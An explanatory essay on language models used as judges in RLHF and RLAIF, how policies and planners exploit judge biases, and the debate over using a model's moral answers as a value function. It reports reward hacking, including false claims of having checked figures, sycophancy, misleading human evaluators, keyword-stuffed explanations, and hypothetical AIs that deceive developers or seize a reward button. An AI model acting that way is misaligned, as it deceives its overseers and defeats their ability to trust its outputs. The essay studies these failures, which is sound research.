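# Language models as judges of good outcomes, and how optimisers exploit them

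## How a language model comes to label or judge outcomes

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates the work of another AI system. It reads an answer, a plan or a report and returns a score or a verdict, which developers use to train the other system or to choose among its proposals. Language models suit this work because their training text contains a lot of information about what people approve of and object to. A more ambitious proposal for aligning powerful AI, or making it act as people intend, relies on the same fact. Developers would ask a language model which outcomes are good and use its answers to guide the powerful AI.

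In reinforcement learning, an AI system improves by making attempts and receiving a reward, a number that is higher for better attempts. In chess the reward comes from the rules, and in some programming tasks it comes from a set of tests. No rule settles whether a summary is fair or a reply to an upset person is kind, so a labeller, which can be a person or a model, has to score the attempts. Since 2017 this job has passed from people to statistical models of people's ratings, and then to general-purpose language models.

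### From human ratings to a model's verdict

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but awkward to define in code. Every so often, a person watched two short clips of the robot's movements and picked the one nearer to a backflip. The algorithm fitted a function to these choices, and the robot practised to raise that function's output. About 900 choices were enough, and they took less than an hour of the person's time. The robot practised for about 70 simulated hours, so the function scored nearly all of the practice without a person watching.

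A reward model is a network that learns from preferences to output a score, which then serves as the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Forty contractors wrote sample answers to prompts and, for about 33,000 prompts, ranked several machine-written answers. A reward model learned to predict the rankings. The policy, as the language model being trained is usually called, then learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

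This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues specified that it had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

The contractors ranked answers because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The standard model turns comparisons into scores by assuming that the chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores r₁ and r₂:

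P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. A score means nothing on its own because the formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions.

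Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used it to train a harmless assistant from a short list of written principles, with no human labels for harms. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They showed a language model a text and two candidate responses, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the better one. Because the model's preference shifted with the order of the candidates, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

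Human evaluators then compared the trained policies with an untreated baseline. On summaries, they preferred the AI-feedback policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time, a difference small enough to be noise. The two policies tied when compared directly. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. People could evaluate these tasks without help, so the result doesn't show how well AI labels work on harder ones.

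A reward model trained on AI preferences learns from early outputs, so it becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried training without one. The language model rated each new output from 1 to 10 during training, and that rating was the reward. This makes the language model a judge in the full sense, because its ratings train the policy directly.

Current judges often work from a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one component proposes the criteria and a judge checks responses against them. For example, one prompt in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells the judge to answer yes, part or no on a single criterion. It also tells the judge to ignore verbosity, style and fluency unless the criterion asks for them,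 presumably because these qualities would otherwise affect its verdict.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think it natural that developers will use each generation of models to judge the training of the next. The judge would then usually be weaker than the policy it evaluates.

### One training step

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training loop. Developers give the model a prompt, collect its responses, rate them, and update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The following invented example shows the arithmetic, using the update rule from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

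The prompt asks for a summary of an inspection report on a bridge. The policy writes four summaries, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The judge reads each one beside the prompt and scores it from 0 to 9. Say the scores are 4, 5, 5 and 8. The training algorithm takes the mean, 5.5, and the standard deviation, 1.5, and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean) / standard deviation

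| Summary | Judge's score | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1.00 | less likely |
| B | 5 | −0.33 | slightly less likely |
| C | 5 | −0.33 | slightly less likely |
| D | 8 | +1.67 | more likely |

The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in proportion to these advantages. Liu and colleagues sampled eight outputs per prompt and ran up to 1,200 steps. They also smoothed the scores by weighting each possible score by the probability the judge gave it, so a judge that gives 60% probability to an 8 and 40% to a 7 returns 7.6. Kenton and colleagues got a similar effect by asking the judge for a verdict eight times and using the share of favourable verdicts.

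The algorithm receives summary D's score of 8 but not the reason for it. The update makes whatever distinguished D from the other three summaries a little more common.

### True value, score and reward hacking

Suppose D scored well because the writer claims in the last sentence to have checked every figure against the original. The writer made no such check, and D leaves out a cracked bearing. A bridge engineer with an afternoon to check it would have given D a 3.

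Two quantities have come apart here. The true value V is how good an output is by the standard people meant. The judge's score J is what the judge returns. J is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for V, and training can act only on J. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the relation as a sum:

J = V + B + ε

B stands for the judge's systematic biases, such as higher scores for length, flattery or self-praise, and ε stands for random noise. Noise tends to average out over many outputs, but the biases persist, and a policy can learn to produce more of whatever the judge is biased towards.

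Reward hacking occurs when J rises while V stalls or falls, because the policy gains reward through errors in the signal instead of by doing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for optimisation that makes true performance worse, while *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also counts exploits that leave it unchanged. The wider definition is more useful for studying judges, because training that only teaches a policy to impress the judge is wasted even if the policy gets no worse at the task.

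An inaccurate judge does not always lead to hacking. Wahi gives the simplest counterexample, a judge that adds the same constant to every score. In the bridge example, a judge that gave every summary one point too many would produce the same advantages as an accurate judge. An error matters only if it changes how the judge ranks outputs the policy can produce.

V is usually hard to observe, which is why a judge is needed. Kenton and colleagues use mathematics problems with known answers. They keep the answers out of training and use them only to check whether accuracy rises and falls with the judge's score. Liu and colleagues use a stronger language model's judgements in place of V. This works for open-ended writing but is a weaker check, because the stronger model is also a judge and makes errors.

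Human labellers can fail in the same way. In OpenAI's 2017 work, a robot meant to grasp objects learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp them to the person watching. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to estimate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported the same thing for arguments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Their policy answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. After RLHF, people accepted more of the policy's answers, though hardly more were correct. In one setting, the share of wrong answers that people accepted (the false-positive rate) rose from 41% to 65%.

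That evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report two faults they found in the code. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. The policy received a shortened passage that lacked the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. When they fixed both faults in one setting and switched to a newer base model, the hacking disappeared and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already had effects in production systems that learn from users' feedback.

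In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal alongside other changes. OpenAI reported that the model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. Most of the company's tests before release had looked good. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days.

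### A judge in training and a judge inside a planner

In all these cases, the labeller's marks shaped a policy during training. The developers can switch the judge off once training ends, but the policy keeps the behaviours it learned, which may include claiming to have checked the figures. The policy need not represent the judge or have any goal of pleasing it.

An agent can also use a judge to choose its actions after training. A planner searches over possible actions and picks the one with the highest score. It might generate 10,000 plans for reducing traffic deaths in a city, have the judge rate each, and carry out the one with the highest score. If the judge mistakenly rates a disastrous plan highest, the planner picks that plan on the first attempt, even without any training against the judge.

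Suppose one output in a thousand contains a trick that earns the top score. If a system produces a single output, it will almost never contain the trick, but if the system produces a thousand and keeps the one with the highest score, there is about a 63% chance that the output it keeps contains the trick.

Milder forms of search against a judge are already in use. Wahi compares three ways to optimise against a score (changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt) and argues that all three can exploit the same error. In one production system, an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt so that the model's explanations used words the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes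 a rewrite of this kind that added a boilerplate preamble full of the right keywords to every explanation.

Most experiments with model judges use them as a source of reward in training, where researchers can plot J and V step by step. The best-known argument against relying on judges is that a planner with a strong search will tend to select whatever the judge most overrates, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. Experiments on training bear on this argument only indirectly. If a policy hacks its judge, the judge had errors that training could reach, but even if it doesn't, a planner searching far more widely still might. Whether training against a judge tends to produce an agent that seeks the judge's approval for its own sake is a separate question.

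The people in these examples made mistakes because they saw only one camera angle, had three minutes to judge a long passage, or liked being agreed with. A language model can read the whole passage, does not get tired, and has been trained on far more writing about what people value than any contractor could read. Replacing the human with such a model may remove the problem, or it may only give the optimiser different errors to exploit.

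## The proposal to ask a language model which outcomes are good

Developers used language models for labelling largely because the models were cheap and quick. The models' ability to label is also relevant to an older worry in AI alignment, that nobody can describe what people value precisely enough for a powerful AI to act on the description. If a language model can read about an outcome and judge whether it is good, perhaps nobody has to write the description.

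### Why values seemed too complex to write down

The best-known form of this worry comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. In the essay, a person has an Outcome Pump, a device that makes any condition its owner specifies come true. The owner's mother is inside a burning building, so the owner wishes for her to be far from the building's centre. The device throws her out of the building, which satisfies the wish as stated.

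The owner could add that she must survive, but she might survive with terrible burns. Ruling out burns would still allow other disasters. Yudkowsky argued that a safe wish would have to include all the judgements the owner would make about the result, and that a full description of those judgements, though finite, would be very long.

Computer scientists call this kind of length algorithmic complexity, the size of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a million zeros has low algorithmic complexity because a one-line program can print it. Yudkowsky thinks human values have high algorithmic complexity, so any short formula would leave most of them out.

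In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay. He wrote that people were citing it as proof that MIRI had expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He called that reading false and pointed out that the device in the story isn't an AI. The essay is about how complex values are, which matters because developers would have to give an AI equally complex goals.

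### The proposal in five premises

People who would use a language model as the source of values can accept everything in the essay about complexity. They disagree that anyone has to write the values out by hand. Their case comes down to five premises:

1. Human writing records a vast number of judgements about what is good and bad.
2. A model that predicts this writing well has learned those judgements.
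3. People can ask the model about an outcome, and it answers in words they can read.
4. Its answers are about as good as an ordinary person's.
5. Its answers can therefore serve as the value function, the rule for rating outcomes that earlier writers thought so hard to specify.

These premises came together over several years, starting with the argument that prediction leads to knowledge of values. The writer who made that argument thought the resulting strategy would probably fail.

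### Learning values by learning to predict

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked whether ordinary deep learning might produce an aligned AI without any special method. He began with a reason for doubt, which is that a model can predict people well without giving developers anything they can use as a target. A computer model that tracked every molecule in a group of people could predict anything they do, so it must contain their values in some form, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values.

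The same is true of trees, since a molecule-by-molecule model of a forest has no part labelled "tree". Yet neural networks trained only to predict often have a simple internal marker for trees, such as one neuron or one direction in their activity. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest. For example, the exact position of a molecule in the bark makes no difference to anything a mile away. A network with limited capacity has to summarise, and different networks arrive at much the same summaries.

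Wentworth thought that "human" was an abstraction of this kind and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Much of his doubt was about whether a property of an abstraction also behaves like an abstraction.

The next step is to get an AI to use that representation. Developers would train the predictive network further on data about what people want, but any such data is a proxy. Suppose people rate an AI's plans and tend to overrate those with a confident summary. A network that already represents what people value can predict most of the ratings from that representation alone. It could predict them slightly better by modelling the raters, including their bias towards confident summaries. Wentworth hopes the ratings are too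 noisy for training to find this better-scoring solution, so that the network uses its representation of what people value instead.

The data therefore has to be good enough for training to lead to human values, but too poor to reveal how people produced it. Wentworth conceded that such data might not exist. The strategy also depends on training stopping short of the best possible score, because a system that reached that score would be modelling the raters. This dependence is worrying because stronger training gets closer to that score.

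Wentworth put the chance of success at this step at 10 to 20%, given a simple representation of values. Multiplying by 70% gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He guessed half that in the long run. The failure he most expected was deception in a loose sense, in which developers would try many objectives and keep the systems that seemed to work, thereby selecting for the appearance of working.

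He took such a long shot seriously because success would be unusually complete. The AI would pursue a basically correct model of human values, so it could help to design its successors without passing on a distorted version of those values. But nobody could be sure that it had worked.

Wentworth thought the main obstacle was finding the representation of human values inside a network, and he doubted that researchers would recognise it if they saw it. A model that answers questions in English seems to make this search unnecessary, because researchers can ask it "Is this outcome good?" without locating the representation themselves.

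A contributor to the online forum LessWrong suggested that developers use a trained language model as an AI's utility function, the quantity the AI tries to maximise. An objector first made the usual point that an AI can understand a value without holding it. The contributor replied that this design removes the distinction, because the AI maximises whatever the language model has learned about values. The objector accepted that but raised two other problems. A language model learns to predict text, so it may repeat the prevailing theory of what people value even if it has picked up evidence that they value something else. And an AI that maximises approval may deceive the approver or take control of the approval signal, even when the simulated approval is perfectly accurate. Someone answered that the design still looked far less likely to kill everyone than an AI maximising paperclips, and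 might be good enough if time ran short.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett made the fullest case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a LessWrong post about GPT-4. People were asking whether GPT-4's good sense should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. The standard reply was that MIRI had never doubted that an AI could understand human values, only that it would care about them. Barnett agreed on the first point but argued that the reply was incomplete.

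He distinguished specifying human values from understanding them and from caring about them. An AI understands human values if it can predict people's judgements. Developers have specified those values if they have a function they can use to score how good any outcome is. An AI cares about the values if they determine what it does. An AI's understanding doesn't give developers a specification, because the AI might lie about what it knows or stay silent.

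Barnett claimed that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards a specification. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Above all, it gave its judgements openly, in text, and was nearly as accurate as an average person. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model that also handled images whether an outcome was good or bad, and use the answers as an adequate value function. He offered to bet against anyone who thought near-future models would be much less reliable at this than people are.

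Barnett then argued that MIRI had once treated this achievement as hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the broom's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said the critical work was to find the right objective and to make sure the AI's search for actions was properly connected to it. Barnett read that as two hard problems and thought GPT-4 was evidence that the first was easier than MIRI had suggested.

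One could object that a powerful AI needs a much better guide than an average person's judgement. Barnett thought this objection changed the standard after the fact, because the judgements missing from the wish about the burning building are ones any ordinary person would make. Yudkowsky had also written that he didn't use "alignment" to mean perfect agreement with human values, and that even building an AI that would not kill everyone was beyond current methods.

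Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that specification was completely solved. When Wentworth suggested that Barnett had missed MIRI's real argument, Barnett replied that he had avoided calling alignment easy, partly because inner alignment (getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal) was unsolved and seemed to be the hard part. He thought solving it completely would at least require researchers to understand how neural networks work inside.

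Even so, a specification might make the caring problem easier. One commenter summarised the exchange in terms of message length. MIRI argued that human values take a very long message to describe, so an AI is unlikely to end up with them by luck. Barnett answered that a very short message is now enough, a line of code that calls GPT and asks it what's good. Barnett agreed that this summary was fair. In 2024 he said that developers would no longer have to make an AI care about something as complex as human value, only about one particular function.

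### Knowing values and caring about them

In a long reply under the post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not expected at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a person would approve of. He considered it straightforward in theory to get something into an AI's predictions, but hard to get it into the AI's preferences. The complexity of values matters for the second task, because a complex thing is harder to get into the preferences than a simple one. He compared better predictions of human judgement to better ball-bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need good bearings, but progress on bearings is no reason to expect that anyone can build it.

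The comparison assumes what it is meant to illustrate, since perpetual motion is known to be impossible and giving an AI chosen preferences is not known to be. It does show why GPT-4's good answers to ethical questions did not change Yudkowsky's mind. Barnett replied that he had never said MIRI expected superintelligences to misunderstand people, which was the claim Yudkowsky had answered.

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, has defended the same position by citing the institute's early papers. *The Value Learning Problem*, part of MIRI's first research agenda, warns in its abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". The paper gives the example of people who understand that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives, because knowing that purpose doesn't make them share it.

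That settles what MIRI believed about understanding, but Barnett had already granted it. Bensinger replied to him that MIRI had never considered the function itself an important part of the alignment problem. Barnett answered with a passage, which he took to be Yudkowsky's, from Arbital, a website that carried many of MIRI's explanations. According to the passage, having an ideal function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value "probably solves the whole problem". The passage supports Barnett on the historical question. It helps his larger case less, because it describes a function that returns true value "in all its glory", and Barnett was offering one that matches an ordinary person's judgement.

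A defender of MIRI's view in the discussion argued that caring is much harder to produce in an AI than knowledge, because feedback from the world corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about chemistry too, and testing its predictions will tend to expose the fault. But an AI that is indifferent to human welfare can be just as good at chemistry as one that cares. Training for general ability therefore improves an AI's beliefs in general but doesn't correct its preferences.

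A sceptic replied that developers decide what training corrects. If half the training examples reward considerate behaviour, then training penalises inconsiderate behaviour just as it penalises false statements. The defender gave the example of an AI whose real goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and which believes that pleasing its developers is the best way to get the chance. It behaves as well in training as an AI that shares the developers' goal, so both earn the same rewards. The example shows that good behaviour in training can't prove that an AI shares its developers' goal, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce AIs that pursue other goals in this way.

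Another commenter in the same discussion used a similar idea to argue against the short message. A common assumption is that training favours the simplest goal that fits the data. A better model of the world makes human values simpler to refer to, but it does the same for other goals. Suppose that referring to human values takes 30 bits and referring to an unwanted goal that fits the training data equally well takes 20. If each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the unwanted goal is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times likelier. If a better model cuts the figures to 15 and 5, the difference is still 10 bits, so the unwanted goal is still about 1,000 times likelier.

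The numbers are invented, and nobody in the exchange offered real ones. But the argument makes clear that Barnett would need to show that a language model makes the right goal simpler *relative to* the wrong ones. A programmer can call GPT in one short line of code, but the goal may not be as simple for the training process to reach, because training doesn't choose goals by sampling lines of code.

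Some participants doubted that the line between prediction and preference was clear. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them. If developers can train a model to flatter people less, they seem to have some control over its motives. Vojta Kovarik, a commenter who broadly sided with MIRI, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences. Kovarik thought the hard part was getting powerful AIs to care *robustly*, so that the caring carries over correctly to new situations and persists when the AI optimises much harder. Kovarik would have become more hopeful if developers had built models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, without adding separate filters.

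Kovarik's version is more useful because people can test it. It also leaves open how human-like an AI's motives have to be. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares the question with image recognition. Image models classify pictures in ways people don't, and changes too small for a human to notice can fool them, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use. An AI with strange motives might also be good enough. The essay is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares are, but still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from taking power.

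### Phoning a friend

If the hard part is making an AI care about good outcomes, a specification of those outcomes is valuable only insofar as it makes that easier or is useful in some other way. One reply to Barnett's post argued that it does neither. "Dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction. Nobody thinks a telephone solves part of the alignment problem, even if a moral philosopher answers, so anyone who finds GPT-4 encouraging has to explain what it offers that the telephone didn't.

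One possible benefit is that a language model can rate far more plans than anyone could ask about by telephone. In another comment, someone on MIRI's side asked whether the benefit was a huge supply of new moral judgements without thousands of human staff. Barnett declined to rest his case on this. He claimed only that specifying values looked easier than MIRI had suggested, whatever use anyone made of that.

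Another commenter objected to comparing the language model to a person on the telephone. That person would be a poor adviser to a superintelligence because they are slower and less intelligent, lack the context of the decision, and couldn't take it all in if the AI tried to explain. A language model built into the agent need not have these limits. It would share the agent's knowledge of the world and follow its reasoning as it happened. The commenter compared it to an adviser as clever as the agent and plugged directly into its brain. If the AI's parts already contain concepts of human values, its designers can refer to those concepts from the beginning, whereas MIRI had earlier pictured an AI that starts with abstract reasoning and works out human values after people have built it.

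According to a comment on *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, an advanced AI would almost certainly work from a learned utility function, built from concepts in its own model of the world. This is because goals such as "maximise paperclips" are concepts that can't be read directly from raw physical data. Such a function could represent human values as easily as any other goal that people can put into words.

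This answers the telephone comparison well, but it defends a different arrangement from the one Barnett described. Barnett's function is useful because people can consult it and read its answers. A judge that shares the agent's internal concepts, and follows reasoning too fast or too intricate for a person, is much harder for people to check. The commenter who proposed it acknowledged that researchers still had poor tools for reading and steering these systems' internal workings. For the built-in concept of human values to guide the agent, something also has to make the agent act on it, which again raises the problem of making the agent care about those values.

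The language-model judges now used in training are closer to the telephone, because they are separate from the policy and are usually weaker than it if each generation of models judges the next.

A defender of MIRI's position responded to the counter-reply by conceding that it would be a small gain if sentences in ordinary language could play an essential role in a powerful AI's thinking, but thought it unwise to put a model's predictions of moral discussion in charge of a superintelligence. The defender thought better goals would be having little side effect on the world, or corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people, and said the training text doesn't contain these goals because they are not ordinary human values. Someone replied that people write about both ideas, and that corrigibility is largely an elaboration of doing what certain people say. The training text does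 contain both ideas, which suggests that developers could ask a language model a narrower question than whether an outcome is good, such as whether the people in charge could still reverse it.

### Whether an ordinary person's judgement is enough

Soares objected to the standard Barnett had set. He wrote that the hard part of specifying values had always been finding concepts "robustly worth optimizing for", which stay good when a very powerful system pursues them as far as it can, rather than working out that someone should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. A person's answers to ethical dilemmas don't show which concepts are robust in this way, and more dilemmas at the same level wouldn't either.

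Barnett replied that if ordinary people can identify such concepts, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares accepted the comparison but denied that ordinary people can identify these concepts, at least directly and in a form suitable for a superintelligence to optimise. He thought careful people could do it indirectly, by specifying a process instead of an answer. For example, Yudkowsky proposed having an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

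Soares thought that using a language model in place of the people in such a process would probably turn out much worse than relying on a careful human, because small errors in the model's picture of how people reflect would compound into large differences in what it recommended. He didn't estimate how large the errors are or how fast they grow. When Barnett asked for something people could do that models would still be unable to do by 2028, Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect models in the near future to come up with an indirect scheme of this kind by themselves. He said the test was only loosely connected to his point, since a model that passed it might still be a bad source of values.

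In *AI #33: Cool New Interpretability Paper* (2023), an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view before reading the replies from MIRI. He thought GPT-4's common sense had to count as some evidence for optimism, since its absence would have counted as evidence against it. But GPT-4 had learned to give answers that people rate well when they have little time to think. He thought this works for now but shows little about what happens under much stronger optimisation, where small errors in the specification matter more.

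### Which premises survive

Nobody in the exchange denied that human writing records human judgements, or that a model that predicts the writing well can predict the judgements. Yudkowsky insisted that a superintelligence would predict them. The objector in the earlier forum discussion raised the only qualification, which was that a model trained on text learns what people write about their values, and this may differ from what they value.

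The premise that people can ask and get a readable answer also holds, and it is Barnett's main contribution. Before models like GPT-4, it was reasonable to imagine an AI that knew what people valued but gave them no usable access to that knowledge. By Barnett's own distinction, though, a model that understood people's values could still lie about them, so its answer is useful only if it gives its real assessment. The participants mostly assumed that GPT-4 answered such questions honestly.

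Soares accepted that GPT-4's moral judgement was close to an ordinary person's, so the fourth premise also stood. However, neither side presented measurements, and they may have meant different things by "human values".

The fifth premise doesn't follow from the other four. If "serve as the value function" means rating everyday outcomes about as well as a person would, Barnett is right, and MIRI's stories about brooms and burning buildings made this look harder than it turned out to be. But if it means giving a powerful AI something to maximise, the argument also needs the premise that human-level ratings remain good enough when a strong optimiser searches for whatever gets the highest rating. Barnett did not argue for that in the post. In 2024, Yudkowsky objected that an AI rewarded by a person pressing a button could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett answered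 that judging work is usually easier than producing it and that AI tools could help the judge stay in control.

The gap between knowing and caring matters more in some designs than in others. When developers train an agent on a judge's scores, they can't be sure that the agent will come to care about what the judge was meant to measure, so Yudkowsky's objection applies in full. A planner, by contrast, is coded to act on the judge's ratings, so the forum contributor was right that understanding and valuing are equivalent in that design. The planner's safety then depends on whether the plan the judge rates highest is actually good.

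## What a model's moral answers measure

Suppose developers describe an outcome to a language model and ask whether it is good. A "yes" might reflect the text that usually follows such a description, what people would say if asked, what they would approve of after careful reflection, or what is in fact good. These four match on most everyday questions, so they are easy to confuse, but a planner that searches for highly rated outcomes may find cases where they differ.

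### One outcome and four possible answers

In an invented case, a company breeds chickens that grow twice as fast and keeps them in crowded sheds. The price of chicken in a nearby city falls by half. Many of the birds are too heavy to walk by the time they are slaughtered.

The text likely to follow a description of a chicken farm depends on the kind of document the description seems to come from. In a trade magazine, the next sentence would probably praise the company's efficiency, and in a campaign leaflet it would condemn the sheds. Neither is a fair sample of opinion, because most people who write about chicken farming have a stake in it or a grievance against it.

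A survey would come closer than a model's answers to what people would say. Suppose 65% of the city's residents call the outcome good, mainly because they buy chicken and have never thought about the sheds where the birds are raised. If the same residents toured the sheds, heard from families who struggle to afford meat, and had a month to argue about the outcome, perhaps 60% would call it bad.

Whether the outcome is good depends on how much the birds suffer and how heavily that counts against cheaper food. Many philosophers think a whole population could reflect carefully and still get this wrong. Others think a good outcome is just one that people would approve of under ideal conditions, so the last two answers can't differ.

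Developers would want a judge for a powerful AI to report what is good or, failing that, what people would approve of on reflection. But researchers have mostly measured what people say.

### How training shapes the answer

A model trained only to predict text does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) note in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that such models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training data. If 80% of passages like the one about the sheds go on to approve, the best prediction gives approval a probability of 80%, however weak the case for it.

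A model may represent a better moral view than its answers express, because predicting careful essays as well as careless posts may require it to track which arguments hold up. *Inside-Out* (2025) offers evidence of a similar gap for factual questions. It defines hidden knowledge as the case where some function of a model's internal state ranks answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. In all three models tested, scoring answers from the internal state revealed more knowledge than scoring them from the outputs, by a relative average of 40%.

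Researchers can measure this gap for facts because they know the right answers. For the sheds, they would have to treat people's verdicts as the right answers, and would then find whatever inside the model best predicts those verdicts. If the model contained a better moral view that disagreed with the verdicts, they would count it as an error.

Models may learn more than one moral standard. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Delphi to predict people's moral judgements. They gave it about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned people of low social status. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure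 fell to 0.2%. They concluded that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices, and the wording affected which of the two its answers reflected.

A model trained to predict text also picks up the habits of its most common sources. Johnson et al. (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, asked a 2021 version of GPT-3, with almost no training beyond text prediction, to summarise texts from several cultures. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because the drafters had already negotiated the wording across cultures.

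Developers then train the model on example answers, and after that on preferences between answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that models expressed during both stages and found that the example answers largely set those values. Preference training on widely used datasets changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed much the same values. When the researchers built datasets in which those values differed sharply, preference training could override the earlier ones. A chatbot's verdict on the sheds may therefore depend more on whoever chose its training examples, who may not have thought carefully about the question, than on the balance of opinion in its training text.

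### Agreement with ordinary people

Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements, mostly by educated white Americans working online. On examples it had not seen, it matched the human label 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on the same collection. An older model, GPT-3, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, so part of the gap between Delphi and GPT-4 probably came from GPT-4's unfamiliarity with the labelling.

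Newer models usually agree with people's moral judgements without special training. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label each of 500 short moral cases and gave the same cases to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The models matched the majority label in 88.3 to 88.9% of cases. The annotators agreed with one another about 88% of the time, so many of the mismatches may reflect disagreement among people rather than model errors. This supports Barnett's claim that a model's everyday moral judgement is close to an ordinary person's.

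The models often gave different reasons from the annotators, though. In one case, a driver refuses to pay a toll in cash because the car is stolen. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant to the toll, while all the models classed it as morally wrong. Across the cases about excuses, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

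A judge that reacts to any wrongdoing in a description will agree with people as long as the presence of wrongdoing predicts the right verdict, but may fail otherwise. Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. They also had only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background.

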